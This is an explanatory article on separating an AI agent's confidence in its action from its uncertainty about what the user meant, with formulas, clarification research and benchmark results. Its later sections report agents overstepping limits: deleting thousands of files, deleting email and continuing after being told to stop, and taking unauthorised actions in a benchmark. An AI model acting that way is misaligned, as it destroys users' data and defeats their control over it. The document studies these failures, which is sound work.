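# Confidence in an action and uncertainty about the request: why AI agents act on ambiguous instructions

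## What an agent has to be sure of before it acts

Action confidence is the probability an AI agent assigns to its chosen action succeeding, given what it takes the task to be. Request uncertainty is how unsure the agent is about which task the user has in mind. Both can be high at the same time, because an agent may be sure how to carry out a task and have little idea whether the user wanted it.

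Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gave the two measures these names and ran an experiment in which agents reported them separately. The underlying idea comes from older research on dialogue and software assistants. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) cites the psychologist Herbert Clark's 1996 work on asking questions to clarify unclear instructions. Microsoft similarly advises designers of AI products that an assistant unsure whom to call can ask "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?", since the question can be less trouble than a call to the wrong person.

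### The agent loop

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. By itself it can only reply. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, which are functions to search the web, read a mailbox, run code or press a button on a website. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* described agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that in this loop the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs to check something with the user.

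At each step, the surrounding software gives the model the user's request, a record of the earlier steps and the latest observation, such as the contents of a web page. The model writes out some reasoning and names one action, which the software carries out. The result becomes the next observation. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses an expense category and files the claim. If the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it doesn't have the figure for the cap and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

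Misunderstanding a request does more harm when an agent acts on it than when a chatbot answers it. Someone who gets an answer to the wrong question can usually notice and rephrase, but an agent may already have sent the email or paid for the flight by the time it reports back. Such agents are now consumer products. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents one that works on a person's behalf across the apps they use every day.

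### "Cancel my subscription"

A user who pays for a news site and a music service tells an agent to "cancel my subscription". The agent searches the user's mailbox, finds receipts from both companies, and learns that both subscriptions are easy to cancel. It logs in to the music service, perhaps because that receipt is more recent, cancels the subscription, and tells the user that the job is done. Every step worked, but the user wanted to cancel the news site and only discovers the mistake the next morning, when the music service doesn't work.

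Just before the final click, the agent would have been right to be almost certain that the cancellation would succeed. But the chance that the user meant the music service was only about one in two, because nothing in the request or the mailbox favoured either company. The agent could have found out which one the user meant by asking "News or music?"

People do ask agents to cancel subscriptions. Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to cancel Netflix and my other subscriptions* advises readers to write a clear instruction that names the service, such as "Cancel my subscription to Hulu", and to check before the agent confirms anything. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the user to notice the ambiguity, which is hard for someone who has been thinking about the news site all evening and sees only one meaning in "my subscription". Asking for approval before each action helps much more if the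 agent names the music service than if it only asks whether to go ahead with the cancellation. Anthropic also notes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval.

### Readings, ambiguity and missing details

A reading is one specific task that a request could mean. The request in the story has two obvious readings, to cancel the news subscription or to cancel the music subscription. Cancelling both is also possible, though the user wrote "subscription" in the singular. A request is ambiguous when it has several plausible readings that call for different actions. "Play some jazz" fits thousands of recordings but need not be ambiguous, because its natural reading is that any jazz will do.

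The user in the story didn't name the company but cared which one it was. A request that leaves out a detail the user has a preference about is underspecified, which is one common way for a request to be ambiguous. The wording can also make a request ambiguous, even when nothing is left out. "Write to Anna and Ben's manager" could mean writing to one person who manages both Anna and Ben, or to two people, Anna and the person who manages Ben.

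Whether a detail is missing depends on the context the agent already has. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a query as underspecified when the query and the available context together are not enough to determine which sequence of actions the user intends. "Cancel my subscription" would have had one plausible reading if the user had spent the previous ten minutes complaining to the agent about the news site.

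People often leave gaps of this sort in what they type. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. They cite Min and colleagues (2020), who found ambiguities like this in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries. That figure may not carry over to instructions for agents, since after a wrong guess in a search the user only has to search again. Their more general point, which does apply to agents, is that training a model on more data will not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from what the user has left unsaid. Training a model on the release dates for every country, for example, would not reveal which country the user had in mind.

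An agent can fill many other gaps in its knowledge by itself. If it does not know where a website's cancellation page is, it can look. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can research from questions of preference or intent "that only the user can settle", and says its models have to learn to tell them apart.

### Confidence scores and where they come from

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a model's output is to be correct. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" with a score of 0.95. Developers can set an agent to act when the score is above a threshold, and otherwise to stop, look for more information or hand the matter to a person. They commonly obtain these scores in three ways.

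A developer can calculate the score from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step they compute a probability for every token that could come next. If "Canberra" is a single token with a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.95. For a longer answer, the developer multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, usually with a correction for length, because otherwise long answers would score low merely for being long. The method needs only one run of the model, but it requires access to the probabilities, and as Matsnev points out, most commercial services do not expose them.

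Another way is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how often its answers agree. If it answers "Canberra" in nine runs out of ten, the score is 0.9. Answers that differ only in wording have to count as the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Actions are harder to group than sentences. The paper points out that two differently written database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls to a tool may return different results because something changed in between. Ten runs also take about ten times as much computation as one, and an agent may have dozens of steps to take.

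The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. The developer adds an instruction such as "state how sure you are, from 0 to 1", and the model writes a number such as "0.9" next to its answer. Matsnev relied on this method because it works with any model, closed or open. The drawback is that the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text, and Lin and colleagues report that models tend to produce high, rounded figures.

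Researchers do not agree on which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes three earlier findings that favor different methods. In one study, stated confidence did better than probabilities estimated by sampling. In another, token probabilities did better on less common questions, and in a third, agreement among samples did better than stated confidence. The paper adds that the best method can change depending on how one measures, even when the answers are the same. A confidence score of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developer obtained it.

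### Calibration and entropy

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence score cannot help anyone pick out the wrong answers because it never varies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. They describe the check as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

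To measure an agent's calibration, we first have to decide what counts as success, and there is more than one reasonable definition. Suppose the agent in the story reports a confidence of 0.98 before it cancels the music subscription, and does the same in thousands of similar cases. That number may be exactly right if success means that the cancellation goes through, but it is far too high if success means that the user gets the cancellation they wanted and half of those users had the other subscription in mind.

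Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of alternatives. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the news and music readings are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and one yes-or-no answer removes it. With four equally likely subscriptions, it would be 2 bits. If the agent has reason to be 90% sure that the user means the music service, the entropy falls to about half a bit, and at complete certainty it is zero. Unlike a confidence score, which applies to a single answer or action, entropy describes the whole spread, so it is suited to measuring how many readings remain plausible.

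### One score for two questions

According to Matsnev, earlier methods that ask an agent for its confidence produce a single number at each step. The thesis to test is that an agent with one score for both questions will tend to act where it should ask. In the story, the agent would most naturally use the number to rate the cancellation, so it gives a score near 1 and goes ahead. If it instead lowered the score to 0.5 because it doubted the user's meaning, the score would look the same as one for a clear request and an unreliable website, where the sensible response is to proceed with care or try another route. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about uncertainty in general: an ambiguous request is a reason to seek clarification, a missing fact is a reason to look something up or defer, and a single number is not enough by itself to tell which response is right.

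Some evidence suggests that models behave as the thesis predicts. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that instruction-tuned language models often commit to one interpretation of an underspecified query and give confidently wrong answers. Telling the models to ask for clarification did not fix this. They either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

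These results do not establish the cause, however. A model may commit to one reading because its only score hides the ambiguity, but it may also do so out of a habit learned in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* gives the second explanation, saying that developers have trained language models mainly to answer questions and much less to judge when they need to ask one. If habit is the whole explanation, training could correct it without a second score. Anthropic reports that it trains its Claude models in ambiguous situations and rewards them for pausing, and that Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Complex tasks are not necessarily ambiguous, so this figure doesn't show whether the extra questions come when the user's meaning is unclear.

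## Two quantities: confidence in the action and uncertainty about the request

To define the two quantities exactly, we number the plausible readings of a request 1, 2, 3 and so on. P(i) is the probability that the user means reading i, given everything the agent has seen so far, and these probabilities add up to 1. S(a, i) is the probability that action a succeeds if the user means reading i. An action succeeds only if the user gets what they wanted under that reading, so a program that runs without an error is not enough.

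An agent that acts has in effect adopted one of the readings. Call it i*. The agent may never spell this reading out, but if it logs in to the music service to cancel, it is working on the reading "cancel the music subscription". The definitions are then:

- Action confidence is S(a, i*), the probability that the action succeeds if the adopted reading is the right one.
- Request uncertainty is the spread of P(i) over the readings. As an entropy in bits, it is −Σ P(i) log₂ P(i).
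- Overall success probability is Σ P(i) × S(a, i), the action's chance of success averaged over all the readings, with more weight on the likelier ones.

Only the overall success probability combines P(i) and S(a, i). The formula for action confidence does not contain P(i), and the formula for request uncertainty does not contain S(a, i). Kirchhof and colleagues write the probability of a model's next word in the same form as the overall success probability, as an average over the tasks that the user might have in mind.

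### The subscription example in numbers

In the two-subscription example, the news and music readings each have a probability of 0.5. Suppose the call that cancels the music subscription works 98% of the time and the website times out otherwise. The call then has a 98% chance of doing what the user wants if they mean the music service, but no chance if they mean the news site, even if it runs without error.

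The agent's confidence in the action is 0.98, and the uncertainty about the request is 1 bit. The overall probability of success is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.49.

A flawless website would raise that figure only to 0.50. When an action suits only the adopted reading, the overall success probability is P(i*) × S(a, i*), which cannot exceed P(i*), the probability of that reading. Better tools or a more skilful model cannot raise it above that limit unless they also help to work out what the user meant.

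If someone asks this agent "how confident are you?", both 0.98 and 0.49 are honest answers, because the question doesn't specify what counts as success. Developers do ask it this way. One of the prompts Matsnev used for comparison includes "Your confidence level (0.0-1.0)" without specifying what the confidence is in. The agent then has to explain what makes it confident, which suggests the action, and what information might be missing or unclear, which could equally concern the request.

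It would be more careful to ask the agent directly how likely the user is to get what they wanted, but this helps only if the agent has thought of the other reading. An agent that has noticed only the music subscription gives that reading a probability of 1, so its overall estimate is 1 × 0.98 = 0.98. Nobody could tell from this score that the agent had correctly multiplied a wrong value of P(i).

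### Four combinations and what to do about each

Since either quantity can be high or low whatever the other is, there are four cases, and they call for different behaviour.

| Action confidence | Request uncertainty | Example | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | "Cancel my gym membership." The user has one gym, with a working cancellation page. | Act |
| High | High | "Cancel my subscription." The user has two, both easy to cancel. | Ask which one |
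| Low | Low | "Cancel my gym membership." The user has one gym, and its website offers no way to cancel. | Check the terms, look for another route, try again |
| Low | High | "Get my money back for the tickets." The user has train and concert tickets, and neither seller's refund rules are clear. | Ask which tickets, then work on the refund |

The case for asking is strongest when the agent is competent and the request is unclear. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) includes both conditions in its definition of the problem, which says a system should look for inputs where the user's intent is ambiguous and the system knows enough to respond correctly once the user has explained.

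When a request is clear but the agent has low confidence in its action, the best response depends on why its confidence is low. Lin and colleagues list causes other than a missing fact. If a tool is unreliable or search results contradict each other, the agent can repeat the query or consult another source. If it made an error in an early step, it may need a new plan. Asking the user what they meant would not help with any of these problems.

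*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a customer who wants a later flight. One agent asks about the customer's preference but also asks for a ticket number that it could have found with its own tools, and the task stalls. Another agent looks up the reservation and the available flights, never finds out what the customer means by "later", and books the wrong one. A third agent succeeds by asking about the preference and looking up the rest.

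Gaps that an agent can fill by itself may be much more common than those it can't. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 events from tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In 89.1% of them, the missing information concerned the outside world, such as the state of an order or the rules on changes, and in 10.9% it concerned the user. Customer service involves a lot of looking things up, so the proportions could be quite different for a personal assistant. The figures also count events and don't measure how much damage a wrong guess would do.

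When the request is unclear and the task is also difficult, the system that Li and colleagues built first checks whether the plausible readings lead to different next steps. If the steps differ enough, it asks the user. It considers looking for more facts only if the steps are roughly the same, because the facts worth looking up may depend on the reading. An agent that studies the train company's refund rules has done unnecessary work if the user meant the concert.

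This reason doesn't cover every case. If one quick search would show that neither seller gives refunds, the agent should search first, because the user's answer could not change the outcome. Zhang and Choi's condition supports this, since it limits questions to cases where the system can use the answer. The agent should therefore ask first by default when each reading needs its own research, but not when one quick check covers them all.

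Some experimental evidence supports using both remedies. Li and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent on tau-bench. Its average success rate was 17.4% without help, 25.2% with a version of the system that could only ask the user, 22.9% with one that could only check facts, and 28.2% with the full system. But on the 50 airline tasks alone, the version that only checked facts did as well as the full system, so the advantage of having both came from the retail tasks. The experiment also did not compare asking first with checking first, so the argument about refund rules is still the main reason for that order.

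### Matsnev's wording

Matsnev defines both quantities in words. Action confidence is the agent's confidence that its chosen action moves toward completing the task, "given the current understanding of the task". That phrase corresponds to i* in the formula, because under it the agent should take its reading of the task as fixed and judge only the action.

The phrase appears in Matsnev's definition but not in the prompt. The agents that reported two scores received the same instruction about confidence as those that reported one, and it did not explain "confidence level". The agents that reported two scores had to write down their request uncertainty before choosing an action, and an agent might infer that its confidence score should exclude doubts about the request. But the instruction does not require this, so an agent that lowered its confidence because the request was ambiguous would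 be following the prompt as faithfully as one that did not.

For request uncertainty, the prompt describes three points on a scale from 0 to 1:

- At 0, the goal "fully specifies every parameter" and has exactly one correct solution.
- At 0.5, it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference, so that the agent "would be guessing on their behalf".
- At 1, critical details are missing and many equally valid interpretations exist.

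For doubtful cases, the prompt adds a test of whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or most likely has something specific in mind. In Matsnev's standard set-up, an agent that gives a score of 0.5 or more must ask for clarification.

These descriptions mix several quantities. The number of open parameters matters at 0 and 0.5, the number of interpretations matters at 0 and 1, and the importance of the missing detail matters only at 1. "Probably" and "equally valid" also bring in probability. If a user with two subscriptions says "cancel my subscription", one parameter is open, the name of the service, and the user has a preference about it, which suggests 0.5. Yet the name is surely a critical detail, which suggests 1, although two interpretations are hardly "many". If the user had sixteen subscriptions, all equally likely to be the one meant, there would still be one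 open parameter, but the entropy would rise from 1 bit to 4 and the chance of a wrong guess from 50% to about 94%.

The score on this scale is better read as a grade of how serious the gap in the request is than as a probability. An agent that chooses 0.5 has judged that the user probably has an unstated preference, so it should put the probability that the request is underspecified above one half. The grade is adequate for deciding whether to ask, since 0.5 and 1 both lead to a question at the standard threshold. However, it can't be used to calculate an overall success probability, because subtracting it from 1 does not give the probability that the adopted reading is correct. Developers also can't check its calibration, because there is no observed success rate to compare it with.

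Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, make the count of open parameters precise. They also use the example "cancel my subscription", and point out that the user may have left open which service they mean, whether to pause or end it, and from what date. Their method starts from the tool's definition, which lists its parameters and the values each can take. It counts a parameter the user has settled as 1 and an open parameter with n possible values as 1/n, then multiplies these numbers. With two possible services, two kinds of cancellation and three possible dates, the result is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12.

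If those twelve possible calls were equally likely readings, the entropy would be about 3.6 bits, far more than the 1 bit in the story. The difference arises because people who write "cancel" seldom mean "pause", and many don't mind which date is used as long as the payments stop. Counting parameters doesn't account for this because it gives every allowed value the same weight.

The approach still has an advantage, because a list of required parameters does not depend on the model's confidence and so can reveal a gap that the model would otherwise fill with a guess. Suri and colleagues argue that methods that infer ambiguity from a model's responses confuse gaps in the request with the model's limits. The list offers only partial protection, because a language model in their system still proposes the candidate calls and can leave out the one the user wanted.

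### Hard cases

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clear my afternoon", and the agent thinks this is equally likely to mean every meeting after noon or every meeting after one o'clock. The entropy over the two readings is 1 bit. But if the first meeting after noon is at two, both readings call for cancelling the same meetings. If cancelling them works 98% of the time, the overall probability of success is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.98, and asking the user which reading they meant would only annoy them. A measure of request uncertainty therefore has to group readings that call for the same action before it measures the spread, or it won't be a useful guide to when to ask.

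Li and colleagues build this grouping into their measure. Their system samples several readings of the user's goal and estimates, for each one, how probable the different next actions are. It then splits the entropy of the next action into two parts:

entropy of the next action = disagreement between readings + average entropy within a reading

In the subscription example, each reading leads to one definite action and the two actions differ, so the whole bit of entropy comes from disagreement between the readings. In the calendar example, both readings lead to the same action, so the disagreement is zero. Entropy within a reading resembles low action confidence, but the two can differ. An agent may see only one sensible action and still expect it to fail, in which case the entropy within the reading is zero and action confidence is low.

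A request can also have a second reading that hardly anyone intends. Zhang and Choi give the example of "She's from Boston", which typically does not refer to Boston, Georgia. If the agent is 95% sure the user means the music service, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29 and the overall success probability rises to about 0.93, but simple counts that ignore probability stay the same, at two readings and one open parameter.

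Entropy can also mislead, because it can rise while the agent's chance of being right stays the same. If the remaining 5% is spread evenly over fifty unlikely readings instead of one, the entropy roughly doubles, to 0.57 bits, but the agent is still 95% likely to be right. The probability of the leading reading is more relevant to deciding whether to act, while entropy is a better guide to how much the user would have to explain. Neither measures how much harm a mistake would do. A 5% chance of error may justify asking the user before deleting files, but not before playing a song.

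Dominant readings can also make a system look better at handling ambiguity than it is. Zhang and Choi tested GPT-3, now a very old model, on a set of questions that includes many ambiguous ones. Without any clarification, it answered 51.8% correctly when each meaning was weighted by how often people intended it, but only 22.7% when all meanings were weighted equally. Much of its success came from following the common reading, which is reasonable for most users but bad for the few who mean something else.

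The definitions fit less well when the user has not made up their mind. P(i) is the probability that the user means reading i, which assumes that they mean one of the readings. Someone who writes "cancel my subscription" after looking at their bank balance may only have decided to spend less. If the agent asks "News or music?", they might reply "Which one do I use less?" Kirchhof and colleagues note that the user may not know the missing information either, so an agent has to consider what the user is able to tell it.

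Some undecided users would be happy with either outcome. Their request has one reading, "cancel whichever you like", and Matsnev's test, whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option, gives the right result. Others would have a preference once they saw the options. For them, P(i) can reasonably stand for the probability that the user would choose option i after hearing the relevant facts. The definitions still work, but the agent should respond differently. It should tell the user that they have not opened the news site since March and let them decide, since asking what they meant would not help.

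A request may seem clear at first and turn out to be ambiguous later. An agent that finds the music receipt first has no reason to doubt what "my subscription" refers to until it finds the news receipt. A customer's request for a later flight may seem specific enough until the agent discovers that the choice is between a flight at midnight and one the next morning. The agent therefore has to revise P(i) at each step as it makes new observations.

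An agent can also be confident in its next action when the request is unclear. Searching the mailbox is useful whichever subscription the user means, so the search is likely to succeed under both readings. The ambiguity starts to matter at the first step where the readings call for different actions, and an agent that waits until then to ask may find that the search has answered its question. It must not wait too long, though, because an action based on the wrong reading may be hard to undo.

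Both Matsnev and Li and colleagues allow for such changes. Matsnev's agents report their request uncertainty again at every step, with their earlier scores and explanations still in view. To judge a whole run, Matsnev considers both the score at the first step, where missing details are usually most apparent, and the highest score at any step. Only the highest score would pick up a second receipt that appears halfway through. Li and colleagues recalculate their two parts as the agent works, and find that disagreement between readings falls mostly in the early steps, while uncertainty about the facts declines more gradually. These are averages over many tasks, so they could easily hide individual tasks in which the disagreement rises late.

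## Problems that resemble an ambiguous request

An ambiguous request is only one possible reason an agent does something the user didn't want. To check for it, we can imagine that the user explains exactly what they meant. If the explanation could change what the agent should do, the request was ambiguous. The request in the subscription story was ambiguous because the user could have meant "the news site" or "the music service", which call for different actions. An explanation wouldn't change what the agent should do if the problem were a hard task, a free choice, an impossible request, a missing permission or a forgotten instruction. These problems can still look like ambiguity from outside, because the agent hesitates, answers differently from run to run, or does the wrong thing.

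### Hard tasks and free choices

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an app crashes when the clocks go forward. The agent tests four explanations, and none is correct. The request is clear, but the agent's action confidence is low. Writing out the request with every detail settled separates difficulty from ambiguity, because any doubt that remains comes from the task.

A request that leaves the choice open is easier to mistake for an ambiguous one. Asked to name a desert animal, a model might answer "camel" on one run and "fennec fox" on the next. Both answers are right, but a confidence score based on token probabilities or on agreement between runs can be low because the model divides its probability among many animals. As with "Play some jazz", the request still has a single reading. The test, which is close to Matsnev's, is whether the user would mind getting a different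 valid answer.

The wording of a request alone can't show whether the user has a preference about a detail they left open. Someone who asks for the name of a desert animal may accept any answer, or may need one with the right number of letters for a crossword. "Book a table somewhere for Friday" leaves the choice of restaurant open if the user eats anything, but it is underspecified if the user is a vegetarian who forgot to mention it. An agent can't find out whether a different choice would matter to the user without more or less asking, so it has to estimate how likely the user is to mind. If it treats every open detail as a possible preference, it will ask about choices that don't matter to the user.

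### Impossible requests and missing permission

A user might ask for a seat on a direct flight that no airline runs. An agent can recognise an impossible request like this by checking whether it could carry out any plausible reading of it. If it can't, it should explain why and perhaps offer an alternative, since clarifying what the user meant wouldn't make the request possible.

A request may still be ambiguous even if only some of its readings can be carried out. Say a user wants to cancel "my film subscription" and has two, one that the agent can cancel online and one that comes with a phone contract and can't be cancelled separately. If the agent cancels the first because it is the only one it can cancel, it has based its reading of the request on what it can do rather than on what the user meant.

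Permission can be missing even when the agent knows exactly what the user wants. Suppose an employee asks an agent to approve the employee's own travel claim. The agent understands the request and is able to carry it out, but company rules require a manager's approval. The test for missing permission is whether someone else would still have to agree if the agent were certain of the user's wishes.

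*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes companies that run several agents on the same systems. These companies grant permissions by role and rarely change them, while the agents' tasks change hourly, so each agent can do far more than its current task requires. The paper argues that an agent should keep to its assignment even when nothing technically prevents it from going further.

Missing permission is harder to distinguish from an ambiguous request when the user is the one who can give it. Someone who writes "sort out my inbox" may or may not be agreeing to deletions, so the missing permission is itself an ambiguity. Someone who writes "tell me what I could delete" is asking for a list and hasn't given permission to delete anything.

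### Instructions that an agent loses or ignores

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. During a long task, the surrounding software may shorten the record of earlier steps to make room, which can remove a rule the user gave at the start. An agent can also break a rule that is still in the record.

In either case the instruction was clear. A developer can confirm this by showing the whole conversation to a stranger. If the stranger can tell what the agent should have done, the request was not ambiguous. The developer can then rerun the failed step several times with the rule placed directly before it. If the agent now obeys, it had probably lost track of the rule. If it still doesn't, a reminder is not enough and the developer needs another safeguard.

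A lost instruction also distorts the agent's estimate of its uncertainty about the request, because the agent can judge how likely each reading is only from the text it still has. Without the instruction, the request may look simpler than it was, and the agent may be sure of a reading that the user had explicitly ruled out.

### What people leave out of instructions

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, studied what goes wrong in the instructions people write for tools. They showed ten volunteers descriptions of 100 online services, ranging from sport to finance, and had each write one instruction per service. They then sorted the faulty instructions among these 1,000 into four classes. The last column of the table gives the result of the ambiguity check for each class.

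| Fault | Share of faulty instructions | Example | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | 56.0% | "Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time | Yes, if the user cares about the detail |
| Several things the words could refer to | 11.3% | The director of "The Matrix", a title with several versions | Yes |
| Incorrect information | 17.3% | A login request with a mistyped password | No, the aim is clear |
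| Beyond the available tools | 15.3% | A request that none of the tools can fulfil | No, it is impossible for this agent |

About two-thirds of the faulty instructions were ambiguous. The proportion could differ in everyday use, since the volunteers wrote the instructions on request and didn't need the results.

An agent sometimes has to ask a question even when the request is clear, as when a user who wants to log in mistypes the password. The agent can discover the mistake by trying the password, but only the user can correct it. How often an agent asks questions therefore doesn't measure how well it detects ambiguity.

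To test models, Wang and colleagues took 200 clear instructions from an existing collection and rewrote them by hand to introduce these faults. For each one, they recorded the question a model should ask, the user's answer and the correct tool calls. A program plays the user. If the model's question is close enough in meaning to the expected one, the program gives the recorded answer. Otherwise, it replies that it can't provide more information. The automatic scoring was 90% accurate when compared with human judgments on 50 cases.

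Wang and colleagues write that models "tend to arbitrarily generate the missed argument", meaning they make up a value the tool requires, such as the time of the alarm. The paper does not report how often this happens. The nearest figure is that GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, asked the expected question for 52% of the instructions with missing information. In the other 48%, it may have invented a value, given up, or asked a question that the program didn't recognise. It may also have invented values in some of the 52%, since a model gets credit for asking the right question at any point, even after a call with a made-up value.

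The 2025 version of the paper also covers models trained to reason at length before they answer. One of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, never asked the expected question, but it made the correct calls for 16% of the instructions with missing information, so it must have inferred or guessed the missing values. Its failures on the other 84% include both invented values and other kinds of mistakes.

GPT-4o did much worse when the words could refer to several things, asking the expected question only 18% of the time. A missing alarm time leaves an obvious gap in the values the tool needs, whereas "The Matrix" fills in the title without identifying the film. Suri and colleagues' method, which counts open parameters, would have the same weakness if it treated the title as settled. But this difference can't fully explain GPT-4o's result, because the older GPT-4 did almost equally well on both classes, at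 74% and 72%.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to check before every call whether the user's request was complete and correct, and to ask if it wasn't. GPT-4o asked the expected question for 90% of the instructions with missing information, and o3-mini for 78%. This seems to conflict with Li, Wu and Meng's finding that models told to ask will ask about everything or ask vaguely. The results differ probably partly because a tool's description lists the values the model needs, which gives it something definite to check. The test also contained only faulty instructions, which makes a habit of asking look better than it would in ordinary use. On a separate set of 200 clear instructions, though, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 54% to 51%.

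Models that asked the right question did not always complete the task. When instructions had missing information, the added check raised o3-mini's completion rate from 16% to 52%, but GPT-4o's only from 34% to 36%. These models are all old now, and newer ones may ask more readily without such a prompt.

### Three incidents from 2026

In September, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, most of the work went well, but the agent rebuilt a testing environment in which some folders were Windows junctions. These look like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere, and the agent followed them into the live project and deleted what it found. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*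 reports that it deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Its source is a Reddit post that is no longer online. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, quotes the developer's instruction as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original", and adds that nobody has independently verified the account.

If the account is accurate, the request was clear and the agent was trying to follow it. The agent was wrong about the disk, because it thought everything inside the copy belonged to the copy. If it had asked "Should I change the copy or the original?", the developer would have repeated the instruction and the agent would have continued. The agent was right to have little uncertainty about the request, but any high confidence in the deletion was misplaced.

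The February incident involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that Yue asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the agent started deleting email. It continued when she told it to stop, and she had to run to her computer to halt it.

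Any stranger reading Yue's message would know that the agent should have waited, so the instruction was clear and the agent didn't follow it. It is less certain whether the agent lost the instruction or ignored it. SmarterArticles suggests that the rule dropped out when the software compressed the large inbox to fit the model's working memory. The agent later wrote that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This is weak evidence, because Yue's question had just mentioned the rule, and a model can easily claim to remember something it has only just read. But compression doesn't obviously explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, since that instruction was new.

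The November case is the hardest to classify. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave Claude a task that he later described as updating the page numbers in old class notes. By the time he came back from lunch, Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) gives the fullest account. Claude reported the deletion before Baude noticed it, called it accidental, and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. It also said it had found an incorrect page reference but had not managed to change the notes. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox.

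As he described it, the request has two readings. "Page numbers" could mean the numbers on the notes' own pages or the notes' references to pages in a book, and Claude's remark about an incorrect reference suggests the second. But neither reading involves deleting a syllabus, so the ambiguity can't by itself explain the loss, and the accounts don't establish what does. Cross points out that neither the model nor the way it accessed the files is public, and lists a misread instruction, a bug in the file tools and overly broad permissions as possibilities. Claude's word "accidental" suggests a faulty command more than a deliberate clean-up, but Claude may have no information about the cause beyond its record of the session.

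### Agents that exceed their authority

Incidents like these reach the news because someone lost files. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, set out to measure oversteps whether or not they do damage. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts the user's sensitive code there in a reply.

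The environment does not block the unauthorised actions, and the agent can always complete the task without them. Zhang and colleagues ran every task on Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, using two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them, and the rate for individual set-ups ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Since the researchers built every task around a situation known to encourage overstepping, these figures don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

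Task difficulty explains little of the overstepping. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, and agents overstepped in 19.1% of completed runs, almost the same as the overall rate. More reasoning didn't help either. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

To estimate how much of the 19.2% involves ambiguity, we have to look at what triggered the agents' behavior. Of the 14 triggers Zhang and colleagues distinguish, two are ambiguity in the sense used here. Either the instruction leaves its extent or stopping point unclear, or a phrase has two plausible readings. Two others come close. The user may give incompatible goals without ranking them, or a standing setting may conflict with a new instruction. In both cases, an explanation from the user could change what the agent should do.

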